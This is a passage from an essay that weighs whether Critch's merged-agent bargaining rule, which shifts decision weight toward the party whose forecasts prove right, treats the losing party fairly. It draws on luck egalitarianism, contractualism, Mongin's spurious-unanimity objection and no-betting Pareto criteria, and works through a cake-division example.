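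Bayesian learners are also fragile. Easley and colleagues show that a Bayesian disappears in competition with a much less informed learning method if its prior excludes the truth. The same happens if the prior includes the truth but the Bayesian makes small random errors in weighing new evidence against old, even when those errors average out to zero. A real government or company that reasons slightly erratically, unlike the theorem's ideal Bayesians, could therefore lose nearly all its weight to a steadier partner, even if it considered the right theory from the start.

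## Does consent given before the bet make the loss fair?

When the cake looks red and Bob gets nothing, Alice has a good answer to his complaint. Bob knew the rule, and he valued the bet at 27 and a guaranteed half at only 20, so he expected to be 7 worse off if he refused. Alice didn't hide her opinion about the colour, and if the cake had looked green, Bob would have eaten all of it. Giving him half now would mean that he'd had a chance at the whole cake without risking the half he could have had for certain.

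This answer assumes that Bob bet for his own sake. If he bet for the good of the coalition, his loss would be a contribution to a common project, and Alice might owe him something for it. But selfish reasons are enough to explain the bet, because it stops appealing to each of them exactly when the shifted weights stop favoring it, which is when half a cake is worth 27. The altruistic side of this debate conceded that if a bet improves both parties' prospects, each would accept it selfishly, or at least not object. The tenth of the weight that Bob keeps after a red cake reflects how badly he was willing to be treated in a case he thought unlikely, and isn't a consolation prize, as leftover money would be.

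We can picture the bet as a trade between futures. Suppose that every possible future happens, and that a component's probabilities measure how much it cares about each one. Alice gives up cake in the green future, which matters little to her, in return for cake in the red one. Bob does the reverse. The trade suits both of them when they make it, but it leaves Bob's future self without cake if the robot sees red, and Bob hardly cared about that self when he agreed. His selfish reasons for accepting the policy therefore hold beforehand, but not once the robot sees red, when he would cancel the bet if he could.

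### Option luck and brute luck

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced the standard terms for Alice's answer in 1981. Option luck is the outcome of a gamble that someone chose to take, and brute luck is the outcome of a risk that they did not choose. *Are Individuals Luck Egalitarians?* (Tinghög, Andersson and Västfjäll, 2017) quotes his examples of a share that rises after he buys it, which is option luck, and a meteorite that hits him although nobody could have predicted its course, which is brute luck. Luck egalitarians, who base a theory of justice on this distinction, consider inequalities from brute luck unfair and those from option luck fair.

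Dworkin also explained why we should leave the results of gambles alone. If winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and both would miss a kind of life they preferred. The cake example supports this. If the winner had to hand over half afterwards, Alice and Bob would always end up splitting the cake, which both liked less than the bet.

His definition, though, requires the gamble to be deliberate and the risk to be an isolated one that the gambler "should have anticipated and might have declined". A bet on one cake meets these conditions. A merger that runs for years fits them less well, because its components accept all at once every bet that their priors could support, on anything the agent might observe. They know the rule, so nobody has tricked them, but each can easily agree to risk a very large loss because it thinks that loss unlikely.

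### Losing through a prior one did not choose

A component chooses whether to merge but doesn't choose its prior, so if it loses because its prior was bad, the loss may seem to be brute luck.

Whether consent makes the loss fair depends on how the loss came about. Suppose the cake had a 90% chance of looking red, but it looked green. Alice judged the odds correctly and lost on the one-in-ten chance, so her loss is option luck, like losing a lottery. Now suppose the true chance of red was only 10%. She was likely to lose from the start, and nothing she believed gave her reason to expect it. Her position is then much like that of the man under Dworkin's meteorite, who could have stepped aside if he had known where it would land.

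After a single cake, we can't tell which of these happened. Over many observations, ordinary luck averages out and errors in the priors remain. In the earlier coin example, Bob has almost no chance of being ahead after 1,000 tosses. That is hardly a gamble, except that nobody can say beforehand which component will lose. So the more complete a loss is, the more it tends to come from the loser's prior, which the loser never chose.

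A defender of consent can reply that people often bet on things they did not choose. If two strangers bet on which of them is taller, neither chose their height, but the shorter one has simply lost a bet. Bob also had a warning, since he knew Alice had the same information and disagreed. If his unchosen prior excuses his loss, Alice's unchosen prior counts equally against her gain. We would then have to cancel both, which would return them to the fixed weights that neither wanted.

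Much of this seems right, but the warning is weaker than it looks. Bob's prior already takes Alice's opinion into account, so he can refuse the bet only by acting against his own beliefs. He is responsible for staking his influence, but hardly for the opinion that made the bet look attractive. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, complains that philosophers have neglected partial responsibility for outcomes and tend to treat responsibility as all or nothing. Bob is plausibly only partly responsible for his loss, and there is no accepted way to work out how much of it he should bear.

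### Consent under pressure, and on behalf of others

*Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) describes a "will-based" view of consent, on which people have a basic moral power to make an outcome legitimate by agreeing to it. On this view, coercion and false beliefs can spoil consent because the agreement then fails to express what the person really wills. The article calls it natural but "not quite correct" to treat this as a purely psychological matter of what someone knew and intended. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has long defended an alternative view, on which people have reason to want their lives to depend on their own choices. He argues that a choice takes away someone's complaint only if the conditions for choosing were good enough, so someone with only bad options can still complain after picking one.

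The options may well be bad in Critch's leading case. He warns that two nations that fail to agree on a shared AI system could end up in an arms race, with less time to make their separate systems safe. If this prospect is equally bad for both, it gives neither an advantage in the bargaining. But suppose Alice could get 28 without the robot and Bob would get 0. Alice would no longer accept the even bet, and could hold out for a policy that gives her the whole cake if it looks red and half if it looks green. This policy is worth 29 to her and 18 to Bob. Bob agrees, because 18 is better than nothing. He now gets at most half the cake, and none if it looks red. He understood the terms and had good reason to accept them, but that does little to show they were fair.

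This is an objection to the starting weights rather than to the shift. A poor outside option can force Bob to start with little weight. But if the resulting policy isn't Pareto optimal, some other policy is better for at least one party and worse for neither, and when the parties disagree about the facts, that policy will often include a bet. So a component that bargained from a weak position has a grievance about its share, but it would have had much the same grievance if the weights had never moved.

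Consent is harder to use as a defense of the loss when a component stands for many people. In a merger between nations, governments would give the consent, but the losers would include citizens who thought the official forecast was wrong and children who had no opinion. A citizen of Bob's country who always expected red loses along with everyone who expected green. Governments do bind their people through treaties and debts, and voters may have given them the authority to do so, which can make the loss legitimate. But the loss still isn't option luck for this citizen, because she never took the gamble and could not have declined it.

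### Does predicting well earn a say over values?

Alice would not need Bob's consent if the extra influence of her values were justified. Critch considers an interpretation on which it is, which he calls "moral realism" after the view that moral questions have objectively right answers. If we take the hidden coin in his proof literally, a component's weight is the probability that its values are correct, and each observation brings the agent closer to the moral truth. If this interpretation were sound, Bob would have no grounds for complaint, because the red cake would be evidence that Alice should have been fed all along.

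Critch does not endorse this interpretation. He calls it "a bit unnatural" and notes that many people regard such mixing of "is" and "ought" as a type error. To see why, suppose Alice and Bob swap their opinions about the cake's colour but keep their own appetites. The same red cake now counts in favour of feeding Bob, although the swap changed only their forecasts and not who ought to eat.

A milder version is more believable. People who understand the world well might also tend to have better values, since deciding what to pursue takes understanding too. But this would justify a much smaller shift. Suppose that one of the two has the right beliefs and one has the right values, and let q be the probability that they are the same person. After the robot sees red, it is 90% likely that Alice has the right beliefs, so the probability that she has the right values is

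0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q).

If q is 1, this value is 0.9, the weight the theorem gives her. If q is 0.6, it is 0.58, and it can never rise above 0.6, however many cakes she predicts correctly. The theorem's weights can come as close to 1 as we like, so this argument supports them only if forecasting skill and moral insight always go together.

There is also a practical case for rewarding accuracy. One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues liked that each component has an interest in providing a model that explains the observations well, and thought this would prevent cheating. That is a reason to offer the reward in advance, but it applies only to the effort and honesty that a component can control. Critch is less confident about honesty, which he lists among the unsolved problems because components might misstate their beliefs to exaggerate how much the agent's decisions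 affect them. Alice's claim to the cake is that Bob staked it, and neither argument shows that she deserves it for being right about its colour.

### Fair chances or fair results

Alice defends the bet because of how it looked beforehand, while Bob objects to how it turned out. Economists have long disagreed about whether fairness depends on people's prospects before a bet or on its outcome.

In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's weighted sum with a case in which two people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided. The sum is the same whether one of them is simply given the thing or we toss a coin for it, but Diamond thought the coin was fairer because it gives the other person a chance. This is an ex ante view of equality, as it concerns chances rather than results. On this view, it is unclear whether the bet over the cake is fair. If the probability of red is p, Alice's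 chance of winning is p and Bob's is 1 − p, which are equal only when p is 0.5. Each of them thinks the bet favours them, so we have to choose a probability before we can say whether the loser had a fair chance.

Marc Fleurbaey proposed a different test in 2010, based largely on outcomes. For each possible outcome, we find the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the distribution in that outcome. We then take the expected value of those levels. The bet always leaves one person with 30 and the other with 0, which anyone who dislikes inequality will consider no better than 15 each. A split gives them 20 each, so it is better by this test, however likely red is.

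In this example the split also has the higher total, so we hardly need to care about equality to prefer it. Suppose instead that half a cake is worth only 14. A fair coin toss for the whole cake is then worth 15 to each of them, so they both prefer it to a split even though they agree about the odds. A mildly egalitarian judge would still choose the split. For instance, if the judge averages the square roots of their utilities and squares the result, 30 for one and 0 for the other is only as good as 7.5 each.

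The obvious reply is that the judge is overruling two people who both want the toss, in a matter that affects nobody else. Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve answer that we should decide as we would with full information. A judge who knew how the coin would land would choose the split in either case, so not knowing is no reason to choose differently. This argument works well for a judge who has to answer for the overall result, but it is less clear that it gives Alice or Bob a claim against the other. Each would have taken the whole cake without apology, so it seems odd for the loser to appeal to a standard that neither would have applied as the winner.

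Elizabeth Anderson raised another kind of objection in her 1999 attack on luck egalitarianism. Her example is an uninsured driver who carelessly causes a crash and lies injured by the road. If justice allows people to suffer the results of their own gambles, she argued, it allows the ambulance crew to leave him there. She thinks a just society guarantees all its members what they need to live as equals, whatever choices they have made. Luck egalitarians can reply that we should save the driver out of compassion, or because nobody should fall below some minimum, even though he was not treated unfairly.

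For a merged agent, Anderson's objection depends on how large the loss is and how much the agent controls. Bob can lose a cake and remain Alice's equal in everything else. But after two more red cakes, his wishes would count for almost nothing in any later decision where they conflicted with hers. That is tolerable if the agent only hands out cake. If it runs much of what two nations depend on, the losing side no longer has the standing that Anderson wants to protect, and even the luck egalitarians' reply gives a reason to leave that side some minimum.

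### Can each party justify the bet to the other?

Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, seems well suited to a deal between two parties. It holds that an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one by one and don't let many small benefits outweigh one person's grave loss. But they disagree about whether a complaint should reflect the risk someone faced or the harm that someone can expect to suffer in the end.

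Johann Frick defended the first option, ex ante contractualism, in 2015. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, retells Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. Anyone who cared only about one child would choose the second. Frick concludes that we should choose it for all of them, because we can truthfully tell every child, including those who die, that we did what was best for them. Ex post contractualists compare a child's death with a paralysed leg and choose the first vaccine.

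Alice can say much the same to Bob, and her position is better than that of the people who give out the vaccine. Nobody asked the children, whereas Bob agreed. (She does have to rely on his probabilities, which she never shared.)

Rüger objects that Frick's view, ex ante contractualism, makes too much depend on whether we know who will be harmed. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and lets us choose whether he fires at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the 25 boxes made of heavy glass, disfiguring those hostages. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, disfigurement leaves a hostage at 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, all contractualists tell us to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected health is about 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if he fires at the others, so ex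 ante contractualism tells us to let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make this difference.

In another of Frick's cases, which is closer to a merger, a vaccine is certain to fail for 1,000 children with a particular genotype. We have tested all the children, but a computer failure has destroyed our record of which ones have it. Those 1,000 are as certain to die as if we knew their names. On Frick's view, we may use the vaccine when the names are lost but not when we know them. A component with a bad prior resembles one of the unnamed children, because it is already almost certain to lose in the long run, although nobody can tell which component it is.

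The comparison is limited because in each of these cases somebody else decides what risk the victims will run, while components decide for themselves. So the objection is stronger against a designer who builds weight shifting into an agent without asking the people it will serve.

Ex ante contractualism also has trouble explaining what we owe people after they lose. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under such paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of being hit, so we should expect about ten injuries. If a lost arm called for a million dollars in compensation, compensating people only for their risk would mean paying each of them one dollar in advance and owing Jeb nothing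 more. Endörfer considers this callous. He thinks ex post contractualists, who are often accused of having to ban air travel, can permit it in many cases if those injured are compensated for the harm they actually suffer.

Bob is not much like Jeb, because Bob agreed to a bet that could have won him the whole cake, while Jeb never agreed and had nothing to gain. Citizens who lose because of their government's forecast are more like Jeb, especially if a win would not have helped them. Compensation is also different, since an airline can pay Jeb and go on flying, but Alice would cancel the bet if she compensated Bob with half the cake.

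*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a problem with each approach. If people can object on the basis of actual outcomes, it becomes hard to justify the risks of most public policy. If they can object only on the basis of expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism differs from adding up harms and benefits. The first problem is serious, because if losing were enough for a valid complaint, two people could never fairly bet on anything that mattered to them. The second is slight in a merger that both components expect to benefit from, because neither is being sacrificed for a larger total.

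### How people judge gamblers who lose

In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) report what they believe was the first experiment on whether people judge risk-taking by opportunities or by results. Participants chose between safe and risky options. The experimenters then paired them, pooled each pair's earnings and asked participants how to divide the money. Many considered only the opportunities people had started with and left the earnings as they were, but most wanted to redistribute some money from lucky risk-takers to unlucky ones. They were much less willing to redistribute between people who had taken risks and people who had played safe. Impartial spectators judged in much the same way as people whose own money was at stake. So most participants did not think that choosing a gamble settled how much the loser should end up with.

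Tinghög and colleagues compared chosen gambles with imposed ones, which that experiment didn't do. They studied 226 students in Sweden. Some could choose between a safe 50 kronor and a coin toss for 150 or nothing, and the others had to take the coin toss. Before learning the results, participants decided how they would divide another 100 kronor between themselves and an anonymous partner, depending on whether the partner had won or lost. In the first experiment, the people dividing the money had faced the same choice or coin toss as their partners. In the second, they were outsiders. The table shows the average amount they gave, in kronor.

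| Who gave, and to whom | Imposed toss | Chosen toss |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, to losers | 47.0 | 38.1 |
| Participants, to winners | 21.6 | 27.3 |
| Outsiders, to losers | 36.3 | 33.6 |
| Outsiders, to winners | 13.7 | 19.1 |

People gave losers more than winners in every case, but the gap was smaller when the partner had chosen the toss. Across both experiments, the gap fell from 24.2 kronor to 12.5. Among the outsiders alone, the drop could have been due to chance. The outsiders were also dividing money they could keep, so they were not fully impartial. Even so, consent seems to have weakened people's sympathy for losers without removing it.

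The participants were harder on people who had refused to gamble. In the first experiment they gave these people 18.4 kronor, less than they gave losers or winners. Outsiders gave them 24.6 kronor, less than they gave losers. The toss was worth 75 kronor on average and the safe option 50, so people may have thought playing safe was foolish. A component that turned down a favourable bet might likewise get less sympathy than one that took it and lost.

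Everyone knew the odds in all these tosses, so nobody lost because of a mistaken prior. The results therefore don't show whether people would regard Bob as an unlucky gambler or as someone who could not have known better. A second reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that human principals would agree to the shift in weights or feel good about it. The reviewer wrote that people often seem to prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

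We also have reason to distrust people's judgements when they do hold losers to their choices. Tinghög and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Möllerström, Reme and Sørensen in which spectators could even out the earnings of people who had been able to insure themselves against some risks but not others. Spectators compensated bad brute luck more readily, but their decisions also depended on choices that had nothing to do with the loss, as if they blamed smokers for an illness that smoking did not cause. In *Choice and Personal Responsibility*, Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2022) report a large study of spectators who could redistribute money between two workers. The spectators accepted more inequality after the workers had made a choice than after brute luck, even when the choice was forced or was a choice in name only. If people let a forced choice count against a loser, their willingness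 to hold Bob to his bet is weak evidence that his consent was good enough to make the loss fair.

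## Does an agreement count if it rests on contradictory beliefs?

Even without Bob's consent, Alice could defend the bet by pointing out that both of them preferred it to a split. She would be relying on what economists call the Pareto principle, that anyone who judges for a group should prefer one option to another if every member does. But Alice wants the bet because she expects red, while Bob wants it because he expects green, and several economists and philosophers have argued that we should give no weight to an agreement of this kind.

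### Spurious unanimity

The argument comes from a paper that Philippe Mongin wrote in 1997 and published much later as *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people want the old way of life to end, and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and ideas to end it. The others love the old way of life and expect only light traffic, which would make things a little more convenient. So everyone wants the bridge. Mongin thinks that an international organisation offering to pay for it should not treat this agreement as a reason to build it.

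Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of a duel. Two people agree to fight because each expects to win. They disagree about who will survive and who ought to, and the two disagreements cancel out. Anyone who respected every unanimous preference would have to approve of the duel.

Mongin argues against the Pareto principle on the grounds that a judge who ranks options for a group should have reasons for the ranking. The fact that people prefer an option isn't itself a reason, since they may have overlooked its consequences or be expressing a passing taste. The principle also allows the judge to use only the members' preferences and their reasons for them, not the judge's own views. The judge can adopt the members' reasons if they share them, but if the reasons conflict, the judge has to decide whose are better, and the principle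 offers no way to do that. The judge is therefore free to reject the bridge, but also free to approve it.

Mongin's algebra applies directly to the cake. Compare the bet with its mirror image, in which Bob gets the cake if it looks red and Alice gets it if it looks green. Alice and Bob each value the bet at 27 and the mirror image at 3, so both strongly prefer the bet. But a judge who counts them equally will be indifferent between the two, whatever the judge believes about the colour, because both give 30 to one person and nothing to the other.

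Smaller disagreements can have the same effect. Suppose Alice puts red at 60% and Bob puts it at 55%, so both expect red. Add a wheel that they agree has an 87% chance of stopping on "go". Alice then gives "red and go" a probability of about 52%, and Bob gives it about 48%. Because she thinks it more likely than not and he thinks it less likely than not, both prefer a deal that gives her the cake if it happens and him the cake if it doesn't over the reverse deal. Mongin shows that, when events can be divided finely enough, any difference in beliefs leads to infinitely many spurious agreements. He assumes that everyone is fully rational, so these agreements don't result from careless reasoning.

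### Why one belief and fixed weights cannot please everyone

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved that a group generally cannot respect every unanimous preference and also reason like a single rational person, with one set of probabilities and one utility function. If the members differ in both, a group that reasons this way and respects their unanimous strict preferences must adopt either the probabilities or the utility function of a single member. If it must also side with one member whenever the others are indifferent, it cannot meet all of these conditions.

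To see why, suppose the robot hands out treats that matter to only one person. Alice would rather have a treat worth 1 to her if the cake looks red than a treat worth 8 to her if it looks green, because 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 8. Bob doesn't care either way. If the robot has a single belief about the colour and respects all such choices of Alice's, it must give red a 90% probability. By the same reasoning about Bob's treats, it must give red a 10% probability. It can't do both, so it has to ignore either Alice's choices or Bob's.

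Critch's merged agent avoids this problem because it has no single belief, but its weights must shift as a result. Mongin and Pivato derive almost the same rule in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (2019), starting from the question of how much ordinary rationality a society can keep if it respects every unanimous preference. In their solution, the society assigns no probabilities to matters its members dispute, and after an event it favours the members who had thought that event most likely.

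Mongin and Pivato call this "an uncommon arrangement". Good predictors presumably prepared better than poor ones, which may justify rewarding the good predictors or compensating the poor ones. Both ideas conflict with the view that we should not settle questions of social ethics by asking whose beliefs turned out to be correct or lucky. Mongin and Pivato do not resolve this conflict, and they accept that their solution is open to the charge of spurious unanimity.

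### Respecting only some agreements

The alternative is to weaken the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require society to respect a unanimous preference only when the members agree on the probabilities of all the events it depends on. Society then no longer has to respect the agreements about the duel and the bridge. This weaker requirement is enough to prove that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with fixed weights, and that its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Dai's early sketch of merging combined utilities and probabilities in the same way, and with equal weights the merged agent always splits the cake.

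Averaging can go badly wrong when people have private information. In an example of Mongin's, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones, say 1%. Alice and Bob each draw a ball in secret and put it back, then estimate the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Suppose each reports 1%. The average is also 1%, but anyone who hears both reports can work out that the number is even, because only someone who drew a white ball would report such a low probability, so they must have drawn two. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance, because each person lacks what the other knows.

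This difficulty counts less against pooling in a merger than in politics. It arises only if Alice and Bob haven't told each other their probabilities, and Critch assumes these are common knowledge. In addition, *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the weaker principle would already know enough to combine their private information. Components that have talked for long enough will have little private information left to combine.

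### Could one belief justify the bet to both?

Restricting the principle to events on which people agree may exclude too much. Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that needs a $1 million investment and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90%. Barry, an investor, puts it at only 30%, but he is happy to provide the money in return for half the profit. The deal would still attract both of them if they shared either estimate. Barry gains on average whenever the chance of success is above about 18%, and Agnes, who risks no money of her own, gains at any chance above zero.

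Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use this case to motivate a more permissive test. Everyone affected must prefer the change by their own beliefs, as usual. There must also be at least one probability distribution under which all of them would prefer the change, though nobody has to hold it.

Agnes and Barry pass, but Alice and Bob do not. If the shared probability of red is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob, and a split is worth 20 to each. Alice prefers the bet only if p is above 2/3, and Bob only if p is below 1/3, so no shared probability makes both of them prefer it.

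Gilboa and colleagues prove that this happens whenever people who dislike risk, or are indifferent to it, start with guaranteed shares of a fixed amount and bet some of it. Such people will give up a guaranteed share only for a larger share on average. If everyone uses the same probability, their average shares must add up to the same total as before, so they can't all be larger. The argument involves no comparison between different people's utilities.

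The result of the test depends on what we compare the bet with. If Alice and Bob would have no cake without the robot, a merger that includes the bet is better for both at any p between 0 and 1. If each could get 10 alone, it is better for both at any p between 1/3 and 2/3. So a merger that includes the bet can pass the test as a whole, even though the step from a split to the bet fails. The test removes one argument for the bet, but it doesn't rank the split above the bet.

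In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) propose a stricter test, under which each party must believe the deal is good for the others too. They imagine a father who tells his daughter that her trade isn't in good faith, because by her own beliefs she is profiting from her partner's mistake. Alice and Bob's bet fails this test, because by Alice's beliefs it lowers Bob's prospects from 20 to 3. She has told him what she believes, which makes this less like a swindle, but a friend who shared her beliefs would advise him to take the half.

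### Does the bet waste cake?

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) tests whether a bet makes the group worse off under each member's beliefs and under every mixture of them. If it does, we can conclude that the bet is bad for the group without deciding whose beliefs are right.

In slides from 2012, Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate this with a bet between two economists about what a pillow is filled with. Each is 90% sure that he is right, and the loser will pay the winner $100. To find out, they have to cut the pillow open and share the $50 cost of a new one. Each expects to gain $80 from the bet and pay $25 towards the pillow, so both want to bet. Whoever is right, together they will lose $50.

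A merged agent might do much the same. If Alice and Bob each lost 5 by checking the cake's colour, they would still prefer to check and bet, since each would expect 22 instead of 20. They would reduce their total from 40 to 20 to learn a fact that neither cares about for its own sake.

Even when looking is free, the bet over the cake yields a total of 30 whether the cake looks red or green, and the split yields 40. So the split is better by Alice's beliefs, by Bob's, and by any mixture of the two. But adding utilities assumes that a unit of Alice's utility counts as much as a unit of Bob's. Suppose we give hers three times the weight. The split then yields 80 in either colour, while the bet yields 90 if the cake looks red and 30 if it looks green. The bet averages 84 by Alice's beliefs, which beats the split, but only 36 by Bob's, so the criterion no longer ranks either option above the other.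 It ranks the split higher only if Alice's share of the total weight is between about 29% and 71%.

Brunnermeier and colleagues also have a version without weights, in which a policy is inefficient if, for each belief in the range, some alternative would be better for everyone, judged by that belief. The bet is inefficient in this sense too, if the robot can randomise. If both people put red at 50%, both would prefer a split. If both put it at 90%, they would expect 27 and 3 from the bet, but 28 and 4 from a lottery that gives Alice the whole cake 80% of the time and splits it otherwise. Because the better alternative changes with the belief, this version doesn't imply that the robot should split.

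Both versions rely on diminishing returns, meaning that the second half of a cake adds less utility than the first. The table shows what happens if we change only the value of half a cake. The totals count Alice and Bob equally.

| Half a cake is worth | Each expects from the bet | Shared probabilities of red that justify the bet to both | Total from the bet | Total from a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
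| 20 | 27 | None | 30 | 40 |
| 15 | 27 | None | 30 | 30 |
| 14 | 27 | 47% to 53% | 30 | 28 |

When half a cake is worth half as much as a whole one, the bet leaves the total value unchanged but still fails the No-Betting test. The only remaining objection is that someone won because someone else was wrong. When half a cake is worth less than that, the bet raises the total and passes both tests. As a group, components whose utility rises in proportion to the resources they control therefore have much less reason to regret their bets than components that badly need a minimum amount.

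### A contract with nobody to judge it

Mongin's argument is about someone who judges on behalf of others and needs reasons for doing so. A merger may not involve such a person. Alice and Bob are making a contract, and each has a good reason to sign. They don't need to have the same reason, just as a buyer and a seller don't.

Mongin allows for this reply. He separates the Pareto principle from what he calls democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate when they come from the people. Voters might elect a president unanimously even though some voted tactically for the candidate they liked least. The Pareto principle doesn't apply here, since their preferences were not unanimous, but the choice is legitimate because they made it. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not serious enough to call that idea into question.

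So Alice and Bob may be entitled to their bet even if their agreement doesn't show that the bet is an improvement. The objection also doesn't affect Critch's practical argument that Pareto-optimal offers make cooperation more likely. It does apply to anyone who recommends bet-like weight shifting because it leaves everybody better off. A regulator, or a designer who builds the rule into a system for other people, is in the position of Mongin's judge. Gilboa and colleagues are most worried about institutions that manage other people's money, such as two pension funds that bet against each other.

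The objection may also rule out too many agreements. Mongin extends it to cases without any uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the destruction and puts up with the comfort, while the other does the reverse. Mongin holds that their agreement is spurious here too. But political compromises often look like this, with each side accepting a package for the sake of the part it likes. If these agreements don't count, very few will. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this result by objecting only to agreements that depend on different beliefs and accepting trades that arise from different tastes. They then need to show that beliefs and tastes differ in a way that justifies this distinction.

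### Can the parties go on disagreeing?

The usual reason for treating beliefs differently is that they can be mistaken. At least one component must be wrong about red, but this doesn't mean either has reasoned badly.

Aumann's 1976 theorem would rule out their disagreement only if they had started from the same prior. In the urn example, when Alice hears Bob's figure of 1%, she realises that he drew a white ball, as she did, and she moves from 1% to certainty. Bob does the same. In more complicated cases they might need to exchange figures many times, because each new figure can reveal more about what the other person knows.

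Critch's components start from different priors, and some economists have doubted that rational people can do this. But Gayer and colleagues find the assumption of a common prior unrealistic, citing the huge volume of trade in financial markets as evidence against it. They acknowledge that people might share a prior and still trade because they aren't sure that everyone else is rational.

People with different priors can disagree rationally, but the objection to the bet still applies, because it never depended on anyone being irrational. Different priors may weaken it a little, because if nothing could show that one prior was right and the other wrong, it is hard to say what the loser's mistake was. Gilboa and colleagues take a middle position. They know of no objective way to find the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel next year, but people can offer evidence and arguments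 about it, and these tend to move everyone's estimates in similar directions.

### Does a little doubt help?

Careful forecasters rarely commit to a single probability, and this could in principle let the merged agent keep its weights fixed without ignoring anybody. Suppose Alice considers any probability of red from 40% to 90% plausible, and Bob any from 10% to 60%. Each prefers a new policy only if it is better at every probability they find plausible. Alice no longer prefers the bet, because at 40% it is worth only 12 to her. A robot that put red at 50% could now respect all their unanimous preferences with fixed weights. Eric Danan and others proved in 2016 that this works whenever at least one probability is plausible to everyone.

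Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows how fragile this escape is. Nakamura allows plausibility to come in degrees, so that a person can have a best guess and take nearby probabilities almost as seriously. A planner can then respect everyone only if some probability is the most plausible one for all of them. If Alice's best guess is 51% and Bob's is 49%, the planner has to ignore one of them, however seriously each takes the other's figure. (The proof assumes that each person cares about something that doesn't affect the others, like the treats above.)

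Doubt deters people from large bets more than from small ones. In Nakamura's model, a person accepts a deal if, at every probability, the expected gain plus an allowance for how implausible that probability is comes to at least zero. If the allowance is 10 times the squared distance between that probability and the person's best guess, and Alice's and Bob's best guesses are 51% and 49%, both would accept an even bet for stakes of up to 0.2 units of utility and refuse anything larger. So modest doubt can make bets between components small without eliminating them.

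Shared doubt can even produce spurious agreement by itself. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. In one state of the world, Ann would gain 30 and Bob would lose 70. In the other, the reverse would happen. Both think the first state could have any probability from 20% to 80%. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would gain 10 on average if that probability were 80%, and Bob would if it were 20%. They therefore agree not to rule out the reform, even though it would leave them worse off by a combined 40 in either state. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society that respects this kind of shared hesitation must usually follow one member's tastes alone.

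*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) builds on the belief-neutral criterion, but its planner must select a belief while suspecting that the members' own beliefs are distorted. That is a sensible worry for a government, but a merged agent has no standpoint independent of its components unless they agree to give it one.

### If probabilities measure how much a component cares

The boldest defence of the bet denies that it rests on contradictory beliefs at all. Two examples from Gilboa and colleagues support this defence, though they didn't intend them to. In one, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple at two bananas and Bob values a banana at two apples, so they swap, and both are better off. In the other, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will rise above $100 and Bill thinks there is a 1/3 chance, so they bet. The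 two cases are mathematically identical if we read "apple" as "a dollar if oil rises above $100" and "banana" as "a dollar if it doesn't".

On the view that some writers call "probability as caring", the bet really is the trade between futures described earlier, and the two components have no fact to disagree about. Suppose Alice and Bob both give red a 50% probability, but Alice cares nine times as much about what happens in a red world as in a green one. A whole cake is then worth 54 to her in a red world and 6 in a green one, and half a cake is worth 36 and 4 respectively. Bob's values are the other way round. Alice still expects 0.5 × 54 = 27 from the bet and 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 4 = 20 from a split, so she makes the same choices as before.

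But the results of both tests change. The bet now passes the No-Betting test, because a shared probability of 50% justifies it to both of them. It also gives a higher total than a split in either colour, since the winner gets 54, while a split gives the two of them 36 + 4 = 40. If this description is right, the bet is an ordinary trade and nobody has exploited anybody.

The two descriptions predict the same choices between policies, so we can't use those choices to determine which is right. Evidence doesn't separate them cleanly either, because a component that cares about whole possible worlds can discard those that an observation has ruled out and keep its relative concern for the rest, which amounts to Bayes' rule. We therefore have to compare what else we would be accepting with each description.

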